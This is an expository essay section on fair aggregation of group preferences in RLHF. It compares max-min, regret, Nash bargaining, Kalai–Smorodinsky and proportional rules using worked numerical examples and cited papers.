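Suppose a third group, C, joins the worked example. It makes up 1% of the population and values b at 0.1 and the other answers at 0. C is now the worst-served group under almost any policy, and only b helps it. The max-min policy now gives answer b 91% of the time and a 9% of the time. This raises C's utility from 0.02 to 0.09 but lowers A's from 0.54 to 0.09.

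One reply is to compare regrets instead of utilities. A group's regret is how far its utility falls short of the best it could have had. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) defines regret this way for decisions under uncertainty, where the worst case is taken over possible states of the world instead of groups. If the developer minimises the largest regret, C no longer affects the result, because its regret can never exceed 0.1. The model returns to the earlier mixture of c and b, which gives A and B 0.54 each. The alignment gap in the MaxMin-RLHF theorem is a regret, although the training loop uses raw utilities.

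Using regret also has drawbacks. The developer needs a model tuned for each group to find that group's best score, though anyone who plans to merge such models already has them. A more serious problem is that a group with a low best score has low regret, whatever the cause. If C's members are nearly indifferent, ignoring them does little harm. But if C scores low because the model writes poorly in their language, their regret is low even though they are badly served. Measuring regret as a fraction of each group's best score gives C influence again, but the policy then becomes a coin toss between a and b, which is worse for both A and B than the mixture of c and b. That coin toss is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for the three groups.

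Regret also depends on which answers are possible. Adding an answer that B loves raises B's regret under every policy that doesn't use it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of options does not generally hold for another, so it estimates people's utilities directly. Regret also depends on how the developer draws the groups. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), a paper on targeting economic policies, describes a rule that badly hurts one of two subgroups but has zero regret when the planner computes regret from their combined average.

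### Working on the loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea without training reward models. They build on DPO, whose loss for each comparison is

−log σ(β × h)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and h is how much more tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss is high when the policy would have predicted the annotator's choice badly. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons, and the group robust version minimises the average loss of the group where it is highest.

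The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It draws a comparison, raises the weight of that comparison's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with a history of high losses therefore get more influence over training. A correction for group size stops small groups from falling behind just because the algorithm draws their comparisons less often.

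However, Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt. A model that knows who is asking can give answer a to group A and answer b to group B, which gives both groups a utility of 1 and leaves nothing to bargain over. They show mathematically that if the policy can take any form, the best policy is the same under the worst-case objective as under the ordinary one. The groups compete only for the limited data and capacity of a real network, so the results are weak evidence about a model that must give everyone the same answer.

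The main test of the group robust method used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, tuned on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan with a variant of the DPO loss. Over five runs, the group robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the ordinary version, and its losses were more even across countries. The algorithm gave extra weight to the two countries that the model had been worst at predicting before preference tuning.

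A group can have a high loss without having low utility. Suppose the members of one group don't care which answer they get and choose at random. The best possible prediction is then 50%, so their loss can't fall below 0.69, while a group whose members agree 90% of the time can reach 0.33. Under the worst-case objective, the indifferent group is permanently worst off, and lowering any other group's loss below 0.69, the level of chance, brings no improvement. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would fix this, but the developer would have to estimate that loss for each group.

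Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective can be too conservative, and offer a compromise:

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst group's loss

At χ = 0 this is averaging, with whatever group weights the developer chooses, and at χ = 1 only the worst-off group counts. When the same formula is applied to utilities in the two-group example, with population weights, the best policy changes in jumps as χ rises. It always answers a until χ reaches 0.29, then always answers c until 0.42, and is the max-min policy after that. Setting χ at 0.25 to give the minority some protection would therefore have no effect. With equal weights, the best policy always answers c until χ reaches 0.08, and is the max-min policy after that. Using χ therefore brings back the dispute over weights that max-min avoids, and the value of χ also has to be justified. Ramesh and colleagues leave that choice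 to future work.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a smoother family of rules. With r₁ to rₙ for the groups' rewards, they combine them as

(1/α) × log of the mean of e^(α × rᵢ)

This approaches the minimum as α goes to minus infinity and becomes the average at α = 0. At α = −10, answer c in the example scores 0.46, between its minimum of 0.40 and its average of 0.55. Choosing α raises the same question as choosing χ.

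### Applying max-min while the model writes

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies max-min during generation, without changing the model. The model generates several candidates for the next stretch of text, typically 16 candidates of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) each. A separate network for each objective predicts the final reward if the model continued from each candidate. The algorithm then finds the objective weights that minimize the achievable weighted value, picks the candidate that scores best under those weights, and repeats the process for the next stretch.

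The objectives here are qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the experiments do not involve groups of people who disagree. Each response gets two scores, and it wins if its lower score is higher than the original model's lower score. With GPT-4o as the judge, max-min decoding won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same procedure with equal weights. The gap was larger when reward models scored the responses. On another dataset with five objectives, equal weights lowered safety while improving the others, and max-min raised safety. Son and colleagues also tested rewarded soups at six settings of the merge coefficient and found a lower worst-case reward than with equal-weight decoding.

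Finding the weights adds under 5% to equal-weight decoding time, but both methods are about ten times slower than ordinary generation. A model trained to imitate the max-min outputs avoids this delay and had a win rate of 57.9%. The max-min method applies its rule separately to each segment of each answer, so a group cannot accept a loss on one prompt for a gain on another. The mirrored prompts in the case for averaging showed that this can leave every group worse off.

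### Whether the rule helps the worst-served group

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) makes the comparison that the MaxMin-RLHF experiments lack, keeping a separate reward for each group and changing only how training combines the rewards. The model answers survey questions for many countries at once, either by predicting how people's answers divide among the options or by ranking the options. The prompt doesn't name a country, so all of them share one answer. Besides the average and the minimum, *APPA* tests adaptive weights, which favour groups that have scored low so far without ignoring the others. A group whose running score is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

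The table shows the score of the worst-served country, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing answers | Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Dividing answers | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| Dividing answers | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Ranking answers | Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Ranking answers | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
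| Ranking answers | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

Training on the minimum clearly beat averaging in the ranking task for two of the models, but in the first two rows of the table it did no better than averaging for the group it is meant to help. In the ranking task with Llama, it left the worst-served country at 0.431, below the 0.450 the model scored before this stage of training. Adaptive weights did best throughout the table. On a second dataset, with demographic groups in the United States, training on the minimum beat adaptive weights in the ranking task for two of three models, though by less than 0.01.

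The results come from small models and are reported as single figures without error bars, and the group preferences are predictions from another model. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. Training on the minimum discards information about the task that the other groups' rewards could provide. It also takes the minimum separately for each question, while the table reports the lowest country average. A policy that protects whichever country does worst on each question need not raise the average of the country that does worst overall.

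Noise is another likely reason. Suppose ten groups all have a true utility of 0.5, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.35 on average, and max-min will steer the model towards a group that is no worse off than the rest. Small groups are the most likely to rank last by chance because they supply the fewest comparisons. The running scores that Srewa and colleagues use smooth out fluctuations during training, but they can't correct a reward model that is consistently wrong about a group.

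*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains the reward model itself to perform about equally well for every demographic group. A group is then less likely to look badly off only because the model predicts its choices poorly. However, a developer can also equalise performance by making it worse for the groups that the model predicts well.

A simpler safeguard is to require a minimum number of comparisons from each group. A win rate estimated from 25 comparisons has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and one from 100 comparisons about 5, so a developer might count a group only once it has supplied a few hundred. Groups below the threshold are then left unprotected by the rule or merged into a larger group whose members may want something else. These are often the minorities that do worst under averaging, and the developer can count them separately only by paying for more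 of their judgements.

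## The case for Nash bargaining

Averaging requires a developer to compare units of utility across groups, and max-min requires comparing levels of utility. Reward models don't provide a basis for either comparison. The Nash bargaining rule avoids both by maximizing the product of the groups' gains over their fallback utilities. However, the developer has to specify the fallback, and that choice can affect the result more than the choice of rule does.

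### Nash's problem and his axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who have to agree on one of several ways to cooperate. He assumed that each knows the other's tastes and that they bargain equally well. Each possible agreement is a point on a graph with one person's utility on each axis, and another point marks what they get without an agreement. They can also agree to let a lottery decide, so the set of points contains the straight line between any two of its members. In the worked example, the corners of this set are the answers a, b and c and the fallback (0, 0).

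A bargaining rule picks one point from every such set. Nash's rule rests on four conditions, or axioms. For groups of annotators they mean the following:

- Pareto optimality: the developer doesn't release a model if another one would serve some group better and no group worse.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two groups leaves the set of possible outcomes unchanged, both gain the same amount. A group gets no advantage from being group A.
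- Scale invariance: multiplying one group's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them and to that group's fallback, doesn't change the chosen policy.
- Contraction independence, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the developer withdraws some answers but the chosen policy is still possible, it remains the choice.

Only one rule satisfies all four, and it maximises (U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B), where d_A and d_B are the fallbacks.

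The worked example shows why. With equal weights and fallbacks of 0, the largest product is at (7/12, 1/2), or about (0.58, 0.50). Scale invariance allows A's utility to be measured in units of 7/12 and B's in units of 1/2. The best point is then (1, 1), and the answers are a at (1.71, 0), b at (0, 2) and c at (1.2, 0.8). None of these pairs adds up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair into the best policy would push the product above its maximum of 1. Now suppose imaginary answers are added until the set fills the triangle between the two axes and the line where the utilities sum to 2. This larger set is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality together select (1, 1). Removing the imaginary answers leaves (1, 1) available as a mixture of c and b, so by contraction independence it is also the solution to the original problem.

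Pareto optimality is the least disputed of the four axioms. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the proof still works if Pareto optimality is replaced by individual rationality, the requirement that each side gain something over its fallback.

Symmetry can apply to groups or to people. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that dropping symmetry while keeping the other axioms leaves the weighted Nash rules, but doesn't determine the weights. Weighting groups by population is equivalent to applying symmetry to people. If 80 people each have A's utility and 20 each have B's, the product over all 100 is U_A^80 × U_B^20, which the weighted rule maximises. Population weights also guarantee each group a share of its best outcome, which matters for proportional shares.

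A bargaining rule can be used to predict what negotiators will do or to advise an arbitrator. Nash meant his as a prediction, and later work supports it under idealised conditions. In one model that Kıbrıs describes, two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and both lose by waiting. As the players become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. Annotator groups, however, don't make offers and can't block a language model's release, so the developer is the arbitrator, and the case for Nash's rule has to rest on whether its axioms are fair.

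At the policy that maximizes the product of utilities, no switch to another policy gives the groups a positive average percentage change in utility. This condition is easier to interpret than the product itself. At the maximum here, (0.58, 0.50), switching to the compromise c would raise A's utility by 20% and lower B's by 20%, while switching to a would raise A's by 71% and lower B's by 100%. The rule doesn't depend on the units of utility because percentage changes don't.

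### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Contraction independence is more controversial. Suppose a new content rule forbids answer a. The equal-weight Nash policy never uses a, so it stays at (0.58, 0.50). But group A has lost its favourite answer, and one might think this should weaken its claim.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms that also singles out one rule for two parties. As Kıbrıs explains, they replace contraction independence with a monotonicity axiom. A party must not end up worse off when new options become available and the other party's best possible outcome stays the same. The resulting rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained. In the example, it picks (0.54, 0.54) when answer a is available. Removing a lowers the most A can get from 1 to 0.70, and the rule then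 picks (0.44, 0.63).

The Nash rule violates the monotonicity axiom. Suppose all three original answers are allowed and the developer finds a fourth, worth 0.5 to A and 0.9 to B. Each group's best possible outcome is still 1. The equal-weight Nash policy now always gives the new answer, so B's utility rises from 0.50 to 0.90 but A's falls from 0.58 to 0.50. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, both groups' utilities rise from 0.54 to 0.64. Developers often find new answers, and it would be awkward to tell a group that a better set of options has left it worse off.

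The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are both scale-invariant, so the arbitrary scale of reward-model scores is not a reason to prefer one over the other. The choice depends on whether an answer that nobody receives should affect the outcome. If it should, developers have to be careful about which answers they count as possible, because under Kalai–Smorodinsky, counting an answer that group A loves but the developer would never allow increases A's claim.

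### Reward models with arbitrary scales

Each cell of the table gives A's utility, then B's, in their original units, when B's reward model has half or twice its original scale. Any rule that uses weights gives the groups equal weight, and the fallbacks are 0.

| Rule | B's scale halved | Original scale | B's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| Max-min | 0.35, 0.70 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.73, 0.36 |
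| Nash | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.50 |

When B's scores double, B gains under averaging but loses under max-min, because its higher scores make it appear well served. The groups' preferences are the same in all three columns. A developer could cause such a change without noticing by training B's reward model on more consistent annotators.

The protection against an arbitrary zero depends on how the developer sets the fallback. If the fallback is a policy, such as the reference model, the group's reward model scores it too, so a constant added to all of the group's scores appears in both U and d and cancels out. If the developer sets the fallback directly to 0, the constant doesn't cancel. For example, adding 0.3 to B's scores while leaving the fallback at 0 makes the equal-weight Nash policy always answer c, and B's real utility falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

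The KL penalty can also break scale invariance if a developer subtracts the same β × KL from every group's reward before taking the product. Doubling B's reward then no longer doubles B's utility, because the penalty stays the same, and the chosen policy can change. Limiting how far the policy may move from the reference model avoids this, since the limit doesn't depend on the rewards.

Scale invariance also discards what may be real information about how much each group cares. If B's members care twice as much about a prompt as A's members do, the Nash rule chooses the same policy as it would if both cared equally. Group C, the 1% of the population introduced in the case for the worst-off group, values b at 0.1 and everything else at 0. If all three groups have equal weight, the Nash policy gives b two thirds of the time and a one third of the time, and A's utility falls from 0.58 to 0.33.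 The rule gives C's preference for b as much weight as B's, even though C has only a tenth as much at stake as A or B.

Population weights limit this effect. With 1% of the weight for C and the rest divided between A and B as before, the policy gives c 56% of the time, a 40% and b 4%. A's utility is 0.79 and B's is 0.26, almost what they were without C. Under max-min, adding C cut A's utility from 0.54 to 0.09. For a developer worried about tiny groups that are hard to please, this is one of the better arguments for the weighted Nash rule.

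### The power of the fallback

In a wage negotiation, the fallback is a real outcome, such as a strike. Groups of annotators have no such fallback, so the developer has to choose one. The table gives the result for several choices, all with population weights of 80 and 20.

| Fallback | Fallback utilities (A, B) | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, worth nothing to either group | 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
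| Refusal, worth 0.3 to B | 0, 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Reference model that gives each answer equally often | 0.567, 0.467 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Reference model that gives a 80% of the time, b and c 10% each | 0.87, 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Random-dictator lottery | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.21 |

B's utility ranges from 0.15 to 0.48 under the same rule, the same weights and the same preferences.

Using the uniform reference model as the fallback leaves little to negotiate. A can't get less than 0.567 or B less than 0.467, so on the Pareto front A gets between 0.57 and 0.62 and B between 0.47 and 0.51. Weights matter little in such a small range. Switching from population to equal weights raises B only from 0.48 to 0.49, whereas with fallbacks of 0 it raises B from 0.27 to 0.50.

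The reference model is a natural choice because tuning starts from it. Using it also lets developers promise that tuning will leave no group worse off than before, at least according to the groups' reward models. Averaging does not guarantee this. With population weights, the tuned model always answers a, so B's score drops from 0.467 under the uniform reference model to 0.

The objection is that a reference model may already favour one group. In the fourth row of the table it mostly gives A's favourite answer, perhaps because A's members wrote most of the training text. Bargaining from this fallback preserves A's advantage and divides only the small improvement that remains, so B ends up with 0.15. If the developer also uses a KL penalty, the reference model affects the outcome twice, as the fallback and as the model the policy must stay near. A developer who thinks the reference model is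 an unfair starting point has a reason not to use it as the fallback.

Although the model takes no side when it refuses, the group that minds refusals least has the strongest bargaining position. If B's members value caution and give refusal a utility of 0.3, B's utility from the agreement rises from 0.27 to 0.44, because B loses less if the groups fail to agree.

A random-dictator lottery is a fallback that depends on neither the existing model nor attitudes to refusal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider it for bargains between moral theories, with each theory getting its way with a probability equal to one's credence in it. Between annotator groups, the lottery answers a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time. Both groups then gain from bargaining, but B gets only 0.21, less than with a worthless refusal as the fallback.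 Group size affects this result twice, through the lottery and through the weights in the product. Equal weights would raise B only to 0.23, so the lottery accounts for most of the effect.

Promising each group its own model if talks fail would leave them no reason to bargain, because both groups would have a fallback of 1 and no single model can give both of them that much.

A developer who may choose any fallback can reach any point on the Pareto front by placing the fallback just below it. The axioms determine only how to divide the gains over a given fallback, so the developer needs a separate argument for the choice of fallback.

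Nash bargaining also gives groups a reason to exaggerate how good the fallback is for them. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), which applies Nash bargaining to the experts inside one network, notes that a player with a better fallback can have a stronger position. Annotators who knew that the reference model was the fallback could therefore help their group by praising that model's answers more than they believed was right.

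They could also understate how much they like a compromise. Suppose c is really worth 0.6 to B instead of 0.4. With equal weights and fallbacks of 0, the Nash policy always answers c, and B gets 0.60. If B's annotators judge c as though it were worth 0.4, the policy answers b one time in six, B's real utility rises to 0.67, and A's falls from 0.70 to 0.58. Kıbrıs reports more generally that, under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk, and so more willing to settle for a sure compromise.

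### Learning the rewards from limited data

So far the utilities have been exact. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, analyse what happens when a developer has to learn each group's reward from a limited number of comparisons before applying a rule. Nash bargaining is their main example. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate all the groups' reward functions together. Each reward is a weighted combination of known features of the answers, and the groups' weightings share a small number of underlying dimensions, so one group's comparisons help to estimate another's reward.
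2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing the reward functions that the group's comparisons leave plausible.
3. Score every policy by its Nash product under the least favourable rewards in those sets, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in the last step guards against answers that look good only because annotators rarely judged anything like them.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

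C* × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per group, M the number of groups, d the number of features, r the number of shared dimensions and δ the permitted chance of failure. C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the answers the best policy would give. The middle term shrinks as more groups join, because every group's comparisons help to estimate the shared dimensions.

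Replacing the Nash product with the average or the minimum gives a bound of the same form. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule mainly determines the social goal, not how hard the rewards are to learn. This removes ease of learning as a possible reason to prefer averaging, but it doesn't show that all three rules are equally reliable in practice. C* depends on the best policy, which differs between rules, so the guarantee is weaker for a rule whose best policy favours rarely judged answers. When groups supply different numbers of comparisons, n is the smallest of those numbers, so a small group with little data weakens the guarantee for everybody.

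The first version of the paper and its later revision also handle the fallback differently. In the first version, a group's fallback on each prompt is the score of the answer it likes least, which is 0 for both groups in the worked example. Subtracting this fallback from the group's rewards keeps the result from depending on where zero falls on the reward scale. The revision drops the subtraction and adds a fixed constant to every reward, large enough to keep them all positive. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies.

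Adding the same large constant to everyone's utility makes percentage changes behave like absolute ones, so the Nash rule turns into averaging. In the example with population weights, adding 0.5 to both groups' utilities is enough to make the Nash policy always answer a, leaving B with nothing. With equal weights, adding 1.4 makes it always answer c, as equal-weight averaging does. The revision requires a constant larger than any possible reward, which here means more than 1. A method can therefore maximise a Nash product and still produce much the same policy as averaging.

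The revision also improves on the first version by averaging each group's reward over prompts before multiplying. The first version multiplies the groups' gains on each prompt and then averages over prompts. Bargaining over each prompt separately can leave every group worse off than bargaining over the totals, as with the mirrored prompts in the case for averaging.

The evidence is a simulation with three prompts, nine answers and 24 parties in three clusters with different tastes. The full method came closer to the best Nash product than pooled reward models did at every sample size, and its policy also did better than the pooled one on the average and the minimum. Zhong and colleagues built the simulation to fit the theory's assumptions and used no language model. Both versions consider only policies that give one fixed answer to each prompt, which rules out the mixtures in the worked example.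 With that restriction, the Nash policy in the example would always answer c.

### Bargaining over each training step

A developer can apply Nash bargaining to each small change to the model during training, rather than to finished policies. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues introduced this method, Nash-MTL, in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) for training one network on several tasks. The same mathematics applies if each task is a group's reward.

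Each group has a gradient, the direction in parameter space that improves its score fastest. For a small update, the group's gain is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the update. The possible agreements are all updates up to a certain length, and the fallback is to leave the model as it is. Write G for the matrix whose columns are the groups' gradients and α for the weights on them. Navon and colleagues show that the Nash solution is the weighted sum of gradients whose weights satisfy

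GᵀGα = 1/α

where 1/α means the reciprocal of each weight. The left-hand side lists each group's gain from the update, so the condition says that a group's weight is one divided by its gain. If the other groups' gradients work against a group, its gain shrinks and its weight rises to compensate.

With two groups, the Nash solution scales both gradients to the same length and adds them. Suppose A's gradient is ten times as long as B's and they point 120 degrees apart. Adding the raw gradients would make B worse off. The Nash update improves both scores, and each group gains half as much as it would from an equally long step along its own gradient.

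Navon and colleagues consider scale invariance the only axiom that is not natural for multi-task learning, but defend it because it stops the largest gradient from dominating. Their results suggest that it accounts for much of Nash-MTL's benefit. On QM9, where a network must predict the chemical properties of molecules, the average shortfall against a separate network for each property was 178% when they summed the losses, 78% with a simpler scale-invariant method and 62% with Nash-MTL. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, a 2026 paper, applies Nash-MTL to language models.

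A series of fair steps doesn't guarantee a fair final model. At every step the fallback is the current model, so each group's earlier gains don't affect the bargain. Training stops once no small update can help every group, which can happen anywhere on the Pareto front. A model that always answers *a* is already at such a point. If training starts from the biased reference model in the fallback table, with utilities of 0.87 and 0.14, and every step leaves both groups better off, group B can't end up with more than 0.17.

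Weights don't solve this. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) adds them by changing the condition to GᵀGα = p/α, where p lists the parties' bargaining power. When the gradients are at right angles, weights of 80 and 20 give A's direction only twice the pull of B's, because the pull grows with the square root of the weight. Training is still only guaranteed to approach a point where no small change helps everyone.

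*Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to demographic groups in two stages. The first uses bargaining to move the model towards the Pareto front without sacrificing any group along the way. The second optimises a fairness goal the developer has chosen, such as the performance of the worst-served group. This split seems right, since bargaining over steps can resolve conflicts during training, but someone still has to decide where on the front the model should end up.

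### Nash learning is a different idea

Nash learning from human feedback, mentioned in the case for averaging, shares only a name with Nash bargaining. It looks for an equilibrium between competing policies, not a bargain between groups. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium using its win rates against rival policies. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players, which are still policies rather than groups.

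The two ideas give different results in the worked example. If annotators never make mistakes, answer a wins 80% of comparisons against both b and c, so the equilibrium policy always gives answer a, and group B gets nothing. The Nash bargaining rule with population weights and fallbacks of 0 gives B 0.27. If the groups are instead the same size, every answer wins half its comparisons and every policy is an equilibrium, even the coin toss between a and b, which both groups could improve on. Equal-weight bargaining rules out that coin toss and selects (0.58, 0.50).

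## The case for proportional shares

In the worked example, averaging with population weights leaves group B with nothing, while max-min serves B as well as a group four times its size. Defenders of proportional shares reject both results because they think a fifth of the population should have a fifth of the influence, which is less than an equal share and much less than a veto.

*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) applies this idea to choices such as how a public broadcaster should divide its airtime between languages. Each of n people controls 1/n of the decision, so she can guarantee an outcome she likes at least 1/n of the time, and like-minded people can pool their shares. The egalitarian rule doesn't allow this pooling. It gives a group with identical preferences the same weight as one person, so anyone who shares her preferences with somebody else can abstain without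 changing the result. Aziz and colleagues accept this when a club has to offer training that every member needs, but think that the size of each group should matter when a city divides its budget.

### The random-dictator lottery

The simplest proportional rule draws a person at random and gives the answer that person likes best. In the example, it answers a with probability 80% and b with probability 20%, so the groups get (0.80, 0.20). Each group could get 1 from its own model, so each gets its population share of that amount. The lottery doesn't compare utilities between groups, so the scale and zero of the reward models don't matter. It also gives nobody a reason to lie, because a person's report counts only if that person is drawn, and a true report then gets them the answer they like best.

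However, the lottery wastes utility. Answering a one third of the time and c two thirds of the time still gives A 0.80 but raises B's utility to 0.27. The lottery misses this improvement because it uses only first choices. Aziz and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can be efficient, immune to lying and fair to every individual in the 1/n sense, even when people only like or dislike each outcome. For that setting they study a variant of the lottery in which each person lists every acceptable answer, and her share goes to whichever of them has the most support from others. If A's members accept a and c, and B's accept b and c, the model always answers c. That gives B 0.40 but A only 0.70, less than its share, because a list of acceptable answers doesn't show how much A's members prefer a.

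Some people may want a share of the decisions more than a share of the utility. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) treats representation as valuable regardless of the reward it brings, and measures a group's share by how often its favourite option is chosen. In the example, maximising the population-weighted product of these shares gives the lottery again, with a chosen 80% of the time and b 20%. By this measure, the mixture of a and c gives B a share of zero, because its favourite is never chosen.

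### A floor under the weighted Nash rule

If utility is what matters, the Nash bargaining rule with population weights and fallbacks of 0 gives the same guarantee as the lottery: every group gets at least its population share of the utility that its own best policy would give it. The proof takes a few lines. Let wᵢ be group i's population share, let no answer be worth less than 0 to anybody, and let π\* be the policy that maximises the sum of wᵢ × ln Uᵢ. Now mix a tiny amount of some other policy π into π\*. The sum changes at the rate

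Σ wᵢ × (Uᵢ(π) − Uᵢ(π\*)) / Uᵢ(π\*)

which can't be positive, because π\* is already the best policy. The weights add up to 1, so this means

Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(π) / Uᵢ(π\*) ≤ 1

Let π be the policy that group j likes best, worth Mⱼ to it. No term in the sum is negative, so group j's term can't exceed 1 on its own. Hence wⱼ × Mⱼ / Uⱼ(π\*) ≤ 1, or

Uⱼ(π\*) ≥ wⱼ × Mⱼ

In the example, the floors are 0.80 for group A and 0.20 for group B. The weighted Nash policy yields 0.80 for A, exactly its floor, and 0.27 for B. Averaging with equal weights would yield 0.70 for A, and max-min would yield 0.54, so both break the guarantee to the majority.

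*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) uses the name proportional fairness for the condition that the sum above is at most 1 for every policy π, and shows that only policies that maximise the Nash product meet it. The condition also protects coalitions that cut across the groups. If a set of people makes up a fraction s of the population, no other policy, with its utilities multiplied by s, would give all of them at least what they have now and at least one of them more. Economists call the set of policies that pass this test the core. The random-dictator lottery isn't in the core, because the whole population (s = 1) can do better with the mixture of a and c.

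The guarantee depends on the fallback. If the fallback is the uniform reference model, the weighted Nash policy gives B a gain of only 0.01, while a fifth of B's largest possible gain would be 0.11. The proof fails in this case because each group's favourite answer is worth less to the other group than the fallback, which makes some terms in the sum negative. Cookson and colleagues also warn against extending the guarantee to harms. A coalition that wants its fair part of a benefit can imagine using its share of the decision on its own, but if every available answer hurts somebody, whatever it picks also hurts outsiders. They conclude that the usual definition of the core makes no sense in that case and propose two replacements.

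### Averaging preference parameters

Weight merging averages parameters instead of utilities. Its effect on minorities is easiest to see in a model much simpler than a neural network. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes such a model for the Moral Machine, a website where people judged which lives a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The data contain more than 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters. For each voter, the method learns a list of numbers representing how much each feature of an outcome counts for or against it, then averages the lists.

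Each list is a scoring vector θ, and an outcome with features x scores θ · x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. With scores like these, averaging the vectors is the same as averaging the scores, so the method is the averaging rule with the voters' scores as utilities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how often the averaged vector sides with a minority. They assume two groups whose members agree among themselves, and outcomes whose features are spherically symmetric, so that the difference between two random outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors then rank a pair of outcomes the same way with probability

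(180° − angle between them) / 180°

Suppose 80% of voters have a vector at 0° and 20% have one at 170°, so the two groups disagree on 94% of pairs. The opposing vectors mostly cancel out when averaged, leaving a vector at about 3°, almost the same direction as the majority's. The majority agrees with this average on 98% of pairs and the minority on about 7%. Most of that 7% consists of pairs on which the two groups already agreed, and where they disagree, the average matches the minority's preference only 2% of the time.

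The next table repeats the calculation for other angles. The last column shows the angular mean, an alternative that averages directions instead of coordinates.

| Angle between the groups | Disputed pairs | Minority wins, arithmetic mean | Minority wins, angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% | 20% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% | 20% |
| 120° | 67% | 12% | 20% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% | 20% |
| 170° | 94% | 2% | 20% |

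Under the arithmetic mean, the minority's share of disputed pairs is always less than its share of the population, and it falls as disagreement grows, reaching 0 if the groups are exact opposites.

The argument so far assumes that voters report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always report a vector that brings the average exactly to its true preference, whatever the minority reports. So in any equilibrium, where neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a minority of 20%, an equilibrium exists only if the groups' preferences are less than about 166° apart.

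*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes the angular mean as a remedy. This is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. In the case above, minimising 0.8φ² + 0.2(170 − φ)² gives φ = 34°. The angular mean is therefore 34° from the majority's vector and 136° from the minority's, so it agrees with the majority on 81% of pairs and with the minority on about 24%.

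Baharav and colleagues' main theorem covers any number of voter types and features, still with spherically symmetric items. A type that makes up a fraction α of the voters agrees with the angular mean's rankings on at least a fraction α of pairs, averaged over many rankings. By the agreement formula, this is equivalent to the type lying at most (1 − α) × 180° from the angular mean. The proof is by contradiction. If a type were further away, a direction on the other side of that type would have a smaller sum of squared angles than the mean, which by definition has the smallest. No fixed scoring vector can guarantee this level of agreement within every batch of items, although the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

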